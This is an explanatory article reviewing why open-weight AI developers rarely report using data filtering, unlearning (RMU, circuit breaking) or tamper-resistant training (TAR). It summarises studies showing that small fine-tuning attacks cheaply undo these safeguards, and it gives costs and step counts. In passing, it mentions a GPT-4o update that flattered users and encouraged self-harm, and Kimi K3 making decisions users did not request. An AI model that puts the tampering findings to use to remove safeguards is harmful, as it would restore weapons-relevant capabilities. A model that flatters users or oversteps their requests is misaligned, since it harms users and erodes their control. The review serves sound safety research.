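# Why tamper-resistant safeguards and hazardous-knowledge removal are rarely used in open-weight AI models

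## Open weights, tampering and the three kinds of safeguard

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and that determine how the model answers. People often call such models "open source", though most developers don't release their training data and code. Prominent examples are DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen series and OpenAI's gpt-oss. A closed model stays on servers its developer controls, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface.

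Open release has large benefits. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), downloadable weights let groups without such budgets study models, adapt them to neglected languages and keep sensitive data on their own machines. People who want help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack can use the same weights. Researchers have therefore published ways to make downloadable models that lack hazardous knowledge or have safeguards that are hard to remove. Few developers of major open-weight models report using these methods, and the reasons are disputed.

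### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

The company behind a closed model can monitor how people use it, ban accounts, and run classifiers, which are smaller models that screen requests and answers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI, adapts an earlier framework that relied on customer identity checks, restrictions on inputs and outputs, and oversight of where a model runs. All of these safeguards require the developer to control access to the model, which it can no longer do after an open release.

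A developer can still publish its classifiers alongside the weights, but anyone running a private copy can leave them out. The UK AI Security Institute's August 2025 guide, *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, describes such add-ons as useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, but trivial for everyone else to disable.

Developers also lose the ability to recall or reliably repair a model once they release its weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 outside evaluators found that an update to the closed GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month from the hosting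 site Hugging Face. A hosting site can delete its copy of a model, which stops many casual users, but determined users can find another copy. A corrected version helps only the people who choose to install it.

### Tampering, and why refusals do not hold

After a model's weights are released, the only safeguards that remain are those the developer built into the weights. For most models that means refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Refusal training is weak protection for open-weight models because it changes when the model declines but leaves most of what it knows in place. An attacker can therefore undo it with a little further training, without having to teach the model any biology or chemistry.

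*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines tampering as modifying a model's weights or its latent representations, the intermediate values the model computes while processing text. The usual form is fine-tuning, or further training a finished model on a smaller dataset. Other forms include deleting part of the network, merging the model with another, and suppressing the internal signal associated with refusals.

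Tse and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid safety training, and others in which the attacker did not have to collect the examples because the model would write them when prompted. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also unintentionally weaken refusals. Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which researchers had specially hardened. For every model, at least one attack greatly increased harmful answers while lowering the model's score on a general-knowledge test by no more than a tenth.

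The size of the largest open models gives some protection, because running and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing power and skill. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the direct risk to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But one capable team can strip a model's safeguards and upload the result for everyone else, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models online that people have fine-tuned to disable their safeguards. They acknowledge that an attacker can undo any safeguard with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so the practical aim is to make this laborious.

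### Where the safeguards fit in the making of a model

Developers build a language model in stages. Pretraining comes first and takes the most computing. In this stage the model learns from up to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text. Mid-training, also called annealing, is a shorter phase on selected and often more technical text. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour, including which requests it refuses. After release, anyone can add another stage by fine-tuning the model.

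Data filtering happens at the start, when the developer removes documents on a hazardous subject from the pretraining text, and ideally from the mid-training text too, so that the model never learns the subject. Tse and colleagues reason that a user cannot reactivate a capability that the model never acquired. The user can still try to teach it, but has to find suitable text and pay for the training. The developer must commit to a filter before knowing how well it works, and may discover that it is bad only at the end of a long training run.

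Unlearning acts on a model that already has the knowledge. The developer assembles a forget set of data on the subject to remove and a retain set of data representing the abilities to keep. Further training then pushes the model towards ignorance on the forget set while holding its behaviour steady on the retain set. Because unlearning needs no new pretraining, a developer can apply it late and to any model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) did much to popularise unlearning for weapons-related knowledge, but proposed it for closed models, where the provider unlearns before serving the model and users never touch the weights. Open release is more demanding because users have the weights, and Tse and colleagues judge that current methods there tend to obscure knowledge without removing it.

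Tamper-resistant training also comes after pretraining, and it aims to make the model resist later attacks. In a common version, the developer simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights until the simulated attack fails or needs far more effort. The training may protect the model's tendency to refuse or an earlier round of unlearning, so some methods count as both tamper-resistant training and unlearning. Newer research also blurs the boundary with filtering by steering hazardous knowledge during pretraining into a small group of weights that the developer can remove before release.

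### How researchers score a safeguard

A successful safeguard leaves a model with a low score on the forget subject and an unchanged score on everything else. The second score is needed because a broken model that answers every question badly would also score low on the forget subject. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on protein sequences with the viral proteins removed. Viral proteins were the forget domain and all other proteins were the retain domain, so the filter succeeded to the extent that it hurt performance only on viral proteins.

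Researchers also score safeguards for open-weight models on tamper resistance, meaning how much fine-tuning a safeguard survives. They report it in training steps, tokens or money, and the choice of unit can change how strong a result looks.

A step is one update of the weights on one batch of data. In *Deep Ignorance*, the best-known study of filtering, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) attacked their models with batches of 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens, or about 33,000 tokens a step. Maiwald and colleagues used batches of 262,144 tokens, eight times as large, so a thousand steps in their study is a much heavier attack than a thousand steps in *Deep Ignorance*. Counting tokens accounts for batch size but not model size, and a larger model needs more computation for each token. Measuring an attack by its cost in dollars accounts for both, but the figure changes with hardware prices.

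The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on biology text, over ten times what the competing safeguards withstood. Maiwald and colleagues calculated that such an attack would take about ten hours on one high-end Nvidia chip and cost roughly $50. That figure is for a model of 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and it assumes that the attacker already has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a language model. Casper and colleagues consider how much of an obstacle the dataset is to be an open question.

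The count also depends on when a capability counts as recovered and who is attacking. Maiwald and colleagues called a capability recovered once the filtered model matched a model of the same size trained on unfiltered data. That rule is clear, but only someone who has trained both models can apply it, and a company releasing a single large model has no unfiltered version to compare. There is also no standard test. Hossain and colleagues describe a field in which researchers choose their own attacks and metrics, and in which defences that survive thousands of steps in their inventors' tests last a few hundred when other researchers attack them.

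### WMDP-Bio and what it measures

For biology, the forget score usually comes from WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy that Li and colleagues published in 2024. It has 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so random guessing gets about 25% right. The questions cover dual-use virology (research with both medical and harmful applications), past bioweapons and bioterrorism, the reconstruction of viruses from genetic material, research on enhanced pathogens, the engineered viruses used in gene therapy, and ways access to pathogens might widen.

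The public questions are not supposed to contain dangerous information, because publishing real weapons knowledge would spread it. Li and colleagues instead collected questions about its precursors, its components and closely related topics, and had experts remove anything sensitive. They kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private check. Two models scored about the same on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning, which is fair evidence that scores on the public questions track knowledge of more hazardous facts.

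WMDP is still a test of facts. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may be unable to combine what it knows into the steps of making a weapon. High scores are now common. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four open-weight models score between 78% and 86%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) collects studies from 2024 in which GPT-4 answered 60–75% of WMDP correctly, but the models under test gave people no significant advantage over an internet search. Those models were much weaker than today's, so the studies show that a model's score may not reflect how dangerous it is, but they provide little evidence about how dangerous current models are.

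O'Brien and colleagues found that the test's multiple-choice format is also flawed, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. However, their filter's list of suspect words came from papers that Li and colleagues had collected to go with the test, so the result may somewhat overstate how well the filter works.

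### The question and five answers to it

Developers of major open-weight models rarely report removing hazardous knowledge or building in resistance to tampering. Casper and colleagues, who read the documentation of popular models for such measures, warn that a model may have safeguards that its technical report doesn't mention. Some developers do report such measures. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported in October that the Chinese developer Moonshot had removed hacking data before publishing the weights of a model it compares with the best American models on coding.

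People who have thought about the gap explain it in five ways, and more than one may be right.

- The methods are not ready, because attackers can undo them cheaply and nobody can yet measure reliably how long they hold.
- They cost too much, in computing, in engineers' time and in the risk of spoiling an expensive training run.
- They remove useful abilities, since the knowledge that could help an attacker also serves doctors, vaccine researchers and defenders of computer networks.
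- The risk that one more release adds is too small to justify the trouble, given what existing models, textbooks and search engines already provide.
- Developers have no reason to bother, because they would bear the expense while the benefit went to the public, and few customers or laws demand it.

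## What major open-weight releases report using

Most of what outsiders know about a developer's safeguards comes from the technical report, which explains how the developer trained and tested the model, and the model card, a shorter description on the download page. Casper and colleagues read these documents for ten families of language models that were popular downloads in late 2025 and noted which safeguards the developers described. They published their review in March 2026.

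### Ten widely downloaded families

Casper and colleagues chose the families using Hugging Face download figures as of 15 October 2025. They took the ten organisations with the most downloads among those that had released a general-purpose model that year, then picked the most downloaded model from each. Where a developer documented several sizes together, as Alibaba did for Qwen3, they reviewed the family as one entry.

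Selecting models by download count gives a good sample of what people use, but a weaker sample of the models most likely to help someone build a weapon, because this method favours models small enough to run on modest hardware. The list includes Llada-8B, a research model with about eight billion parameters, but no models from Moonshot AI, even though its models were the largest open ones in nine of the twelve months before July 2026, by the company's own count in its launch post *Kimi K3* (2026).

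For each family the reviewers looked for five safeguards. Two of them concern the release itself: opening access in stages, and marking a model so that people can trace its copies. The other three bear directly on hazardous knowledge and tampering:

- safety-related data curation, meaning any selection or removal of training data for the sake of safety;
- tamper-resistant training;
- tampering tests, in which the developer fine-tunes or otherwise modifies its own model to see what a malicious user could get out of it.

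The review graded each developer by how much it wrote: no mention, one to three sentences, a paragraph, or a section or paper of its own. Cleaning data to improve a model's performance did not count, nor did ordinary refusal training or the separate screening models that some developers publish alongside their weights. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia had all released such screening models, so a grade of "no mention" does not mean that a company ignored safety.

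Six of the ten developers mentioned data curation for safety. IBM gave it a section in its Granite 3.3 documentation. OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft gave it a paragraph each, while Alibaba and Google wrote no more than three sentences each. DeepSeek, LG, Z.AI and GSAI-ML (the group behind Llada-8B) did not mention it. None of the ten mentioned tamper-resistant training or described staged release or tracing. Only OpenAI reported tampering tests, in a separate paper on gpt-oss.

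The count of six probably overstates how many developers filter pretraining data for safety. Casper and colleagues point out that some of the paragraph-long accounts concern safety work during mid-training or post-training. The accounts are also graded by length, so a long passage about offensive language would earn a higher grade than a single sentence about removing bioweapons research.

### The same questions in 2026

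Developers have since replaced many of these models. Z.AI, for example, has moved from GLM-4.5 to GLM-5.2. A review of the old documentation cannot show whether the new documentation is fuller. The table gives Casper and colleagues' findings, along with answers to the same three questions for two models that Moonshot released in 2026. The first ten rows describe only the versions named.

| Model family | Developer | Year of documents | Safety-related data curation | Tamper-resistant training | Tampering tests |
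|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | 2024 | Dedicated section | No mention | No mention |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | 2025 | Paragraph | No mention | Separate paper |
| Nemotron-Nano | Nvidia | 2025 | Paragraph | No mention | No mention |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 2024 | Paragraph | No mention | No mention |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 2025 | 1–3 sentences | No mention | No mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 2025 | 1–3 sentences | No mention | No mention |
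| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 2025 | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| EXAONE-Deep | LG AI Research | 2025 | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| Llada-8B | GSAI-ML | 2025 | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.AI | 2025 | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 2026 | Data appendix covers quality only | None in the account of post-training | None among the listed benchmarks |
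| Kimi K3 (launch post and model card) | Moonshot | 2026 | No mention | No mention | No mention |

*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes a pretraining text collection of web pages, code, mathematics and general knowledge. Moonshot checked each part for correctness and quality, ran experiments to keep the mixture diverse, and gave extra weight to code. For images and video, it removed duplicates and applied further quality control. The report does not describe removing any hazardous subject. However, it refers readers to the earlier Kimi K2 report for most of the data processing, and K2.5's training began from a nearly finished copy of K2. If Moonshot had filtered K2's data for safety, K2.5 would have inherited some of the benefit, even without any mention in the K2.5 report.

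Moonshot's researchers present their model's score of 41.3 on CyberGym as one of its strengths. The test requires a model to find known vulnerabilities in real open-source software from brief descriptions. In the same comparison, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17.3 and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 scored 50.6. The researchers took the result as further evidence of skill in security-related software analysis, but they did not estimate how an attacker might use that skill once the weights were public.

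Moonshot's next major release, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters. The limitations section of its launch post lists unstable output when software fails to pass back the model's earlier reasoning, a tendency to make decisions the user did not ask for, and a worse user experience than the leading closed models offer. None of these limitations involves misuse. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, mentions safeguards only in connection with competitors. Its notes on an in-house coding benchmark give the number of tasks that rival models refused, including ten out of 80 that triggered the cybersecurity safeguard on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

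The launch post and model card are poor sources for details of training data, though. Moonshot left those details to a technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), which followed on 27 July, so the last row of the table shows only what the company chose to disclose at the point of download. Three months later, Moonshot announced that it had cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as a post-trained version of K3. News outlets covered the change, including Reuters in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026).

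### Which data developers filter out

These findings seem to conflict with a recent claim by people who know the field well. Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, open their October 2026 study of protein models by calling pretraining filtering "one of the most common safeguards for open-weight language models". Much of the conflict disappears once one asks what the developers are filtering out. Nearly every developer filters its data in some way, for at least four different purposes:

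- Quality filtering removes duplicates, errors and badly written pages, so that the model learns more from the same amount of computing. Moonshot's work on Kimi K2.5 is of this kind.
- Toxicity filtering removes abusive and pornographic text, often by blocking whole websites. Casper and colleagues call it a common practice in building datasets, though one without a shared standard.
- Filtering for child sexual abuse material removes illegal images and videos, and is especially important for models that generate pictures.
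- Hazardous-knowledge filtering removes text that would teach a model how to make weapons or break into computers.

The first three do little to limit weapons-related knowledge. A journal article on how a virus evades the immune system is well written, polite and legal, so it would pass all three, and a quality filter might even rank it above ordinary web pages. Only the fourth kind would catch it. Casper and colleagues also conclude from the research so far that removing an entire field of science or engineering can give a safeguard that resists tampering, while filtering for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity, does not.

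Maiwald and colleagues describe filtering in the fourth sense, as the removal of information relevant to a dual-use capability, and state that production models use it widely. They cite Meta's report on Llama 3, a 2025 report on Google's Gemma, and a 2024 paper by Soldaini and colleagues about an open dataset. Casper and colleagues cite the same Soldaini paper as an example of blocking websites with a lot of adult and toxic content. They also found no more than three sentences about safety-related curation in Gemma 3's documentation. This evidence supports the claim that developers commonly filter for safety in a broad sense, but only weakly supports the claim that they commonly remove weapons-related knowledge.

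The review found six developers that curated data and none that used tamper-resistant training. This supports calling data curation the most common safeguard that survives an open release, though it can still be rare in the form that would matter for weapons. The description fits specialised biology models better than general language models. Maiwald and colleagues call filtering the safeguard of choice for biology models, and the developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open both left out large sets of viral data.

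The review has a single column for all safety-related curation, so its grades for developers of general language models such as IBM, Nvidia, Microsoft and Alibaba do not show whether those companies removed hazardous science, pornography or something else. The evidence is clearest for OpenAI. In discussing the removal of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, Casper and colleagues cite gpt-oss as a case in which tests found the filter ineffective. Moonshot reported quality control for K2.5 and the removal of hacking data for K3.1 Pro. The UK AI Security Institute says that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have reported looking into filtering "certain harmful content" from pretraining data. That phrase covers several kinds of filtering, and looking into a method is a weaker commitment than using it on a released model.

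Developers write little even about less contested kinds of filtering. Casper and colleagues also reviewed image and video models that other researchers had linked to deepfakes. The case for filtering these models' training data is strong because modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Yet only the developers of FLUX and Wan2.x mentioned safety-related data curation, in one to three sentences each. Stability AI did not mention it for either of its models in the review, Stable Diffusion 1.x and Stable Video Diffusion. A short or missing passage about filtering may therefore reflect a general habit of writing little about training data rather than a particular reluctance to deal with weapons.

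### What outsiders cannot check

Casper and colleagues present their review as a record of what developers disclosed, and explicitly not as a scorecard. They write that the blank entries could mean that developers seldom use these techniques, that developers use them without documenting them, or that effective methods do not yet exist.

Unreported use is more plausible for data filtering than for tamper-resistant training. Developers treat their training data recipes as trade secrets, and a company that discloses almost nothing about its data could easily not mention a filter. It might also have a security reason to keep quiet, since an attacker could use a detailed list of what it removed to decide what to put back. Tamper-resistant training is still a research topic, and a company that had made it work on a large model would have an impressive result to publish. It seems unlikely that ten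 developers were all using it without reporting it.

Casper and colleagues write that when developers report filtering their training data, the model cards often omit how much data the filter removed and how much computing it took, which makes it hard to compare filters or explain why some succeed and others fail. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have said they looked into filtering, but the UK AI Security Institute writes that the methods they use, how they evaluate them and how well they work are not publicly known. The institute's researchers nevertheless rank curating training data as one of the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open-weight models, along with full-access audits, in which outside examiners can modify the model as an attacker would.

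Researchers have proposed cryptographic methods, known as proof of training, that could in principle let a developer prove how it trained a model, for instance that it left out a certain type of data, without revealing the data. Casper and colleagues judge this computationally prohibitive at present, because the developer would have to generate a mathematical proof covering trillions of pieces of data and billions of parameters. Even if the proofs took less computation, the methods would still work best for simple properties, such as whether a particular item was in the data. "Hazardous biology" has no clear boundary, so someone would first have to decide what belongs in it. Casper and colleagues expect proof of training to be useful for safety only in niche cases.

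Without such a proof, outsiders have to test the finished model, and a test can reveal a missing filter more easily than it can confirm that one was used. If a model answers most questions on a subject correctly, either the developer never filtered that subject or the filter failed. The four open-weight models with high WMDP scores in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* kept most of the knowledge that the test covers, regardless of what their developers wrote about data curation. A low score is harder to interpret, because the developer may have filtered the data, suppressed the knowledge afterwards through unlearning, or trained the model to decline such questions.

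Fine-tuning can distinguish between these explanations, because a model recovers suppressed knowledge much faster than it learns a subject it never saw. But few outsiders can run that test on the largest models. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on systems with 64 or more accelerators (specialised AI chips). Casper and colleagues also report that some major open-weight developers do not consistently promise legal protection to researchers who test their safeguards in good faith, and that some impose contract terms or technical barriers against such testing.

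## The view that the methods are not ready: unlearning and tamper-resistant training

When Casper and colleagues reviewed ten popular model families, they found no mention of tamper-resistant training. One explanation is that the methods a developer could apply after pretraining do not work well enough. A company that used one would risk damaging its model for a safeguard that an attacker could remove in a few hours. Most of the evidence comes from three methods published in 2024, RMU, circuit breaking and TAR, because outside researchers have tested these most closely. All three interfere with the model's activations (also called latent representations).

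### RMU

Li and colleagues published the RMU method (representation misdirection for unlearning) together with the WMDP test. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's activations as input. RMU fine-tunes the model so that hazardous text produces useless activations at one chosen layer, and the later layers then receive no useful input.

The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and picks a random direction, u. During training, the developer feeds the model passages from the forget set and measures how far its activations are from a distant point in that direction:

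forget loss = average of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² over forget-set passages x

Here h(x) stands for the activations of the model in training, c is a number that sets how far away the target point is, and ‖ ‖² is the squared distance. A second loss keeps the activations on harmless text close to those of the frozen copy, h₀(x):

retain loss = average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over retain-set passages x

Training then reduces the forget loss plus α times the retain loss, where a larger α protects more of the model's general ability. The first version of the method, CUT, had a less arbitrary target. It compared the model's activations on prompts describing it as a novice and as an expert in a subject, and pushed them towards the novice activations. Both versions take little compute because they measure the losses at a single layer and change the weights of only three layers, so Li and colleagues could use the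 method on a model with 34 billion parameters. They used Wikipedia text as the retain set because text too close to the forget set tended to bring back the unlearned knowledge.

RMU works on an unmodified model, but fine-tuning can undo most of its effect. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) tested it on Meta's open-weight Llama-3-8B-Instruct. RMU lowered the model's WMDP-Bio score from 70.5% to 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and its score on a general-knowledge test by only 1.5 points. After fine-tuning attacks, the WMDP-Bio score rose to 64.9% on average. Li and colleagues had proposed RMU for closed models, so this result does not contradict their claim, but it shows that the method is a poor fit for open release.

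Such a recovery could mean that fine-tuning taught the model the biology again, which requires the attacker to supply the missing knowledge, or that it uncovered knowledge that never left the weights, which is much easier. Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test to distinguish the two in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*. They split the facts that a model was supposed to have forgotten into two groups, chosen so that knowing one group would not help in guessing the other. They retrained the model on 628 questions from the first group and tested it on 157 from the second. As a check, they ran the same procedure on invented birthdays that a model had never seen, and the model scored no more than 31% on the held-out ones. A much larger recovery on real facts would therefore have to come from knowledge still in the weights.

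After retraining, models unlearned with RMU and two other methods reached at least 88% of the accuracy of an original model given the same retraining. That figure covers knowledge from pretraining, in models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on the retain set. On a set of historical dates, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set had dropped to 25%, and retraining still recovered the dates. They also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the RMU model that Li and colleagues had released.

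High recovery in this test is strong evidence that the model kept the knowledge, but low recovery does not prove that the knowledge is gone, since another attack might still recover it. Deeb and Roger found recovery under 35% when they used two of the three methods (all but RMU) to remove facts that the model had recently learned through fine-tuning. Experiments that teach a model facts and then unlearn them can therefore overstate how well a method removes weapons-related knowledge, which mostly comes from pretraining.

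### Circuit breaking

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced a method for interrupting a model that has started to produce harmful text. A clever prompt can get past refusal training, but circuit breaking acts on the activations that accompany harmful text, however the user obtained it.

The training again compares the model with a frozen copy of itself. The main loss uses the cosine between the two sets of activations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

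rerouting loss = average of max(0, cos(h(x), h₀(x))) over harmful passages x

Once the new activations are at right angles to the old ones, the loss is zero and stops changing them. RMU pushes the activations for all hazardous text towards the same random target, while circuit breaking only requires that they no longer resemble the old ones. A retain loss like RMU's holds the activations on harmless text steady, and its weight grows during training. The retain set also contains examples of the model refusing requests. Leaving these out made the model more robust but less capable.

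The original tests dealt mainly with attacks that leave the weights alone, such as adversarial prompts. They left out fine-tuning, which an open-weight model also needs to be tested against. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) added that test in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They adapted circuit breaking to remove biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compared it with seven other unlearning methods under 11 attacks, five that used prompts and six that tampered with the model.

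They gave each method a single score:

unlearning score = (fall in WMDP-Bio − fall in general ability) / (original WMDP-Bio − 25%)

A score of 1 means that the model does no better than chance on WMDP-Bio and has lost no general ability. Circuit breaking had the highest score, 0.96. It cut accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 70% to 26%, while general ability, a weighted average of three tests, fell by about one point. The strongest of the five prompt attacks raised WMDP-Bio accuracy only to 28%, but the strongest tampering attack raised it to 66%, close to the unprotected model's 70%.

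The fine-tuning attacks in this study used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. One step restored more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Tamirisa and colleagues had similarly found that fine-tuning weakened refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, a model with circuit breaking complied with an average of 85% of harmful requests, compared with 73% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

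Che and colleagues used one small model and unlearned on only 1,600 short passages, so a more thorough application might last longer. But the attacks were so small that it would have to last much longer to matter.

### TAR

Tamirisa and colleagues developed TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), the best known form of tamper-resistant training. The method has two stages. The first is an unlearning step similar to RMU, which pushes the activations on hazardous text towards random values. On its own, this step gave almost no protection. WMDP-Bio fell to 27.3% and rose again to 61.6% after attacks. The second stage consists of an inner loop inside an outer loop:

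1. The inner loop plays the attacker. It takes a copy of the current weights and fine-tunes it for 64 steps, for instance on hazardous biology text.
2. At several points along the way, TAR measures how uncertain the attacked copy is about the next word in hazardous text. The measure is entropy, which is highest when the model considers every possible next word equally likely.
3. The outer loop goes back to the original weights and adjusts them so that the next attacked copy will be more uncertain. A retain loss keeps the general abilities in place.
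4. The process starts again with a new simulated attack, 750 times in all.

In symbols, with θ for the model's weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, TAR looks for the θ that minimises

λ × average over attacks of L(attack(θ)) + retain loss(θ)

where L is the negative of the entropy and λ sets how much the developer cares about resistance. An exact calculation would have to trace how each change to the original weights affects a copy 64 steps later, which is too expensive for a large model. TAR uses a shortcut and applies the correction worked out for the attacked copy directly to the original.

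Earlier work had tried to make the attacker's training error as large as possible. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this disrupted the first few steps of the attack, but the attack then recovered. Choosing L to maximise entropy instead kept the simulated attacker from making progress over all 64 steps.

The first version of the paper, in August 2024, reported that the safeguard withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning in tests with 28 simulated attackers. Four months later, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran some of those tests on the released model with the original code. They ran each attack five times, changing only the random order of the data. The original paper had reported that two of the three attacks failed completely and that the third brought the WMDP-Bio score back to about 45%. In the new runs, the best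 of the five attempts at each attack brought the score above 60%, close to the unprotected model's score. The published numbers were within the range of the new runs, so the original paper had reported its results correctly, but an attacker can run an attack several times and keep the best result.

Qi and colleagues found other weaknesses in the original testing. Small changes to the attack's settings made it succeed much more reliably. Two of the 28 simulated attacks had already broken the safeguard in the inventors' own tests, but the headline average hid this. The first released version scored around 25% in the standard WMDP format but above 45% when Qi and colleagues asked it the same questions in a chat and read its full answers. They concluded, as Deeb and Roger had for other methods, that the knowledge was still there.

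Tamirisa and colleagues accepted much of this. They traced the weakness in the chat format to hazardous biology that had slipped into their retain set. They traced the variation between runs to a fault in a widely used software library, which had made their test attacks too similar to the training attacks. In the revised paper, they claim resistance to hundreds of steps, and their attacks run for 500 by default. Averaged over 26 attacks, the WMDP-Bio score rises from 28.1% before tampering to 35.2% after.

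Che and colleagues support this narrower claim. Only one of the nine fine-tuning attacks they tried on TAR raised its WMDP-Bio score by more than ten points. The table below shows their results for the three methods. Its last two columns give performance before tampering on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, which grades longer written answers.

| Model | WMDP-Bio before tampering | WMDP-Bio after strongest tampering | MMLU | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
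|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 70% | 71% | 64% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 57% | 59% | 6.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 66% | 61% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 36% | 54% | 1.2 |

TAR was the only one of the three that resisted tampering, but it alone also left the model badly damaged. Che and colleagues gave it an unlearning score of 0.09 because its writing was often barely fluent, and they called its resistance "unremarkable" for that reason, since a model that can do very little is easy to protect. Some of the damage may come from Che and colleagues' own training runs, because Qi and colleagues measured a smaller drop on MT-Bench, from 6.8 to 5.3, in the version that TAR's developers released.

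They found severe damage elsewhere in that released model, though. Its score fell from 74.4% to 4.8% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and from 54.7% to 21.1% on HumanEval, a programming test. It often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" This was worse in the corrected version than in the first one, so removing the hazardous biology from the retain set had made the model both safer and less useful. The model also became more willing to help with harmful requests outside biology, possibly because the new training overwrote some of its earlier refusal training. On one set of such requests, its rate of harmful answers rose from 4.3% to 18.8%.

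Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that the method lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general ability, by an average of 10.6 points across the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity versions, but MMLU did not reveal the collapse in maths. A developer can weaken the method by lowering λ. Reducing it from 4 to 1 in the biology version raised MMLU from 54.7% to 62.5% and WMDP-Bio after attacks from 35.2% to 39.9%. The milder setting looks like a good trade-off on those scores, but none of these studies tested it on maths and programming.

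Users can still customise a model treated with TAR for other purposes. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the biology version on economics texts, its economics score rose by five points and its WMDP-Bio score stayed near 30%. They warn, however, that fine-tuning on data that contains material like the forget set may produce a generally poor model, which probably rules out TAR for a pharmaceutical company or a university hospital.

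The method also takes a lot of computing. The settings above amount to 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning (750 rounds of 64) to protect a model against attacks of about 500 steps, and Tamirisa and colleagues used eight of Nvidia's A100 chips for a model of eight billion parameters. Longer simulated attacks gave longer protection, so protecting a model for more than a few hundred steps would take more computing. Tamirisa and colleagues list scaling to larger models among the method's open problems, and Kimi K3 has 350 times as many parameters as the model they used.

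### Methods and tests since 2024

These results are now about two years old, and Casper and colleagues list many newer proposals, including methods that delete parts of the network, methods with other training objectives and further variations on training against simulated attacks. Inventors often report that their safeguards survive fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no safeguard that outside testers had confirmed to last beyond several hundred steps. Methods that lasted through more than one round of fine-tuning tended to damage general knowledge and fluency, as TAR did.

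Some of the newer methods may be better than that. Casper and colleagues note that nobody has compared all the types thoroughly, and without the standard test that Hossain and colleagues found missing, the inventors' own results are hard to compare. This supports developers who hold back, because a company has no good way to tell which of a dozen methods works when each looks strong in its own paper. The history of a neighbouring field is also discouraging. Qi and colleagues point out that after more than a decade of research on protecting image classifiers and other models against inputs designed to fool them, defences from leading conferences still regularly fail against slightly modified attacks.

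TAR and its successors assume that an attacker will fine-tune the model, but tests published in 2026 found a different kind of weakness. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried simpler, well-known attacks that involve no fine-tuning. They tested models protected by TAR and by SEAM, a newer method that makes a model lose its general abilities when someone fine-tunes it for harm. The attack success rate rose from less than 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the case. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports substantial increases in harmful answers under similarly simple attacks from three open-weight models, one of which had a self-destructive safeguard.

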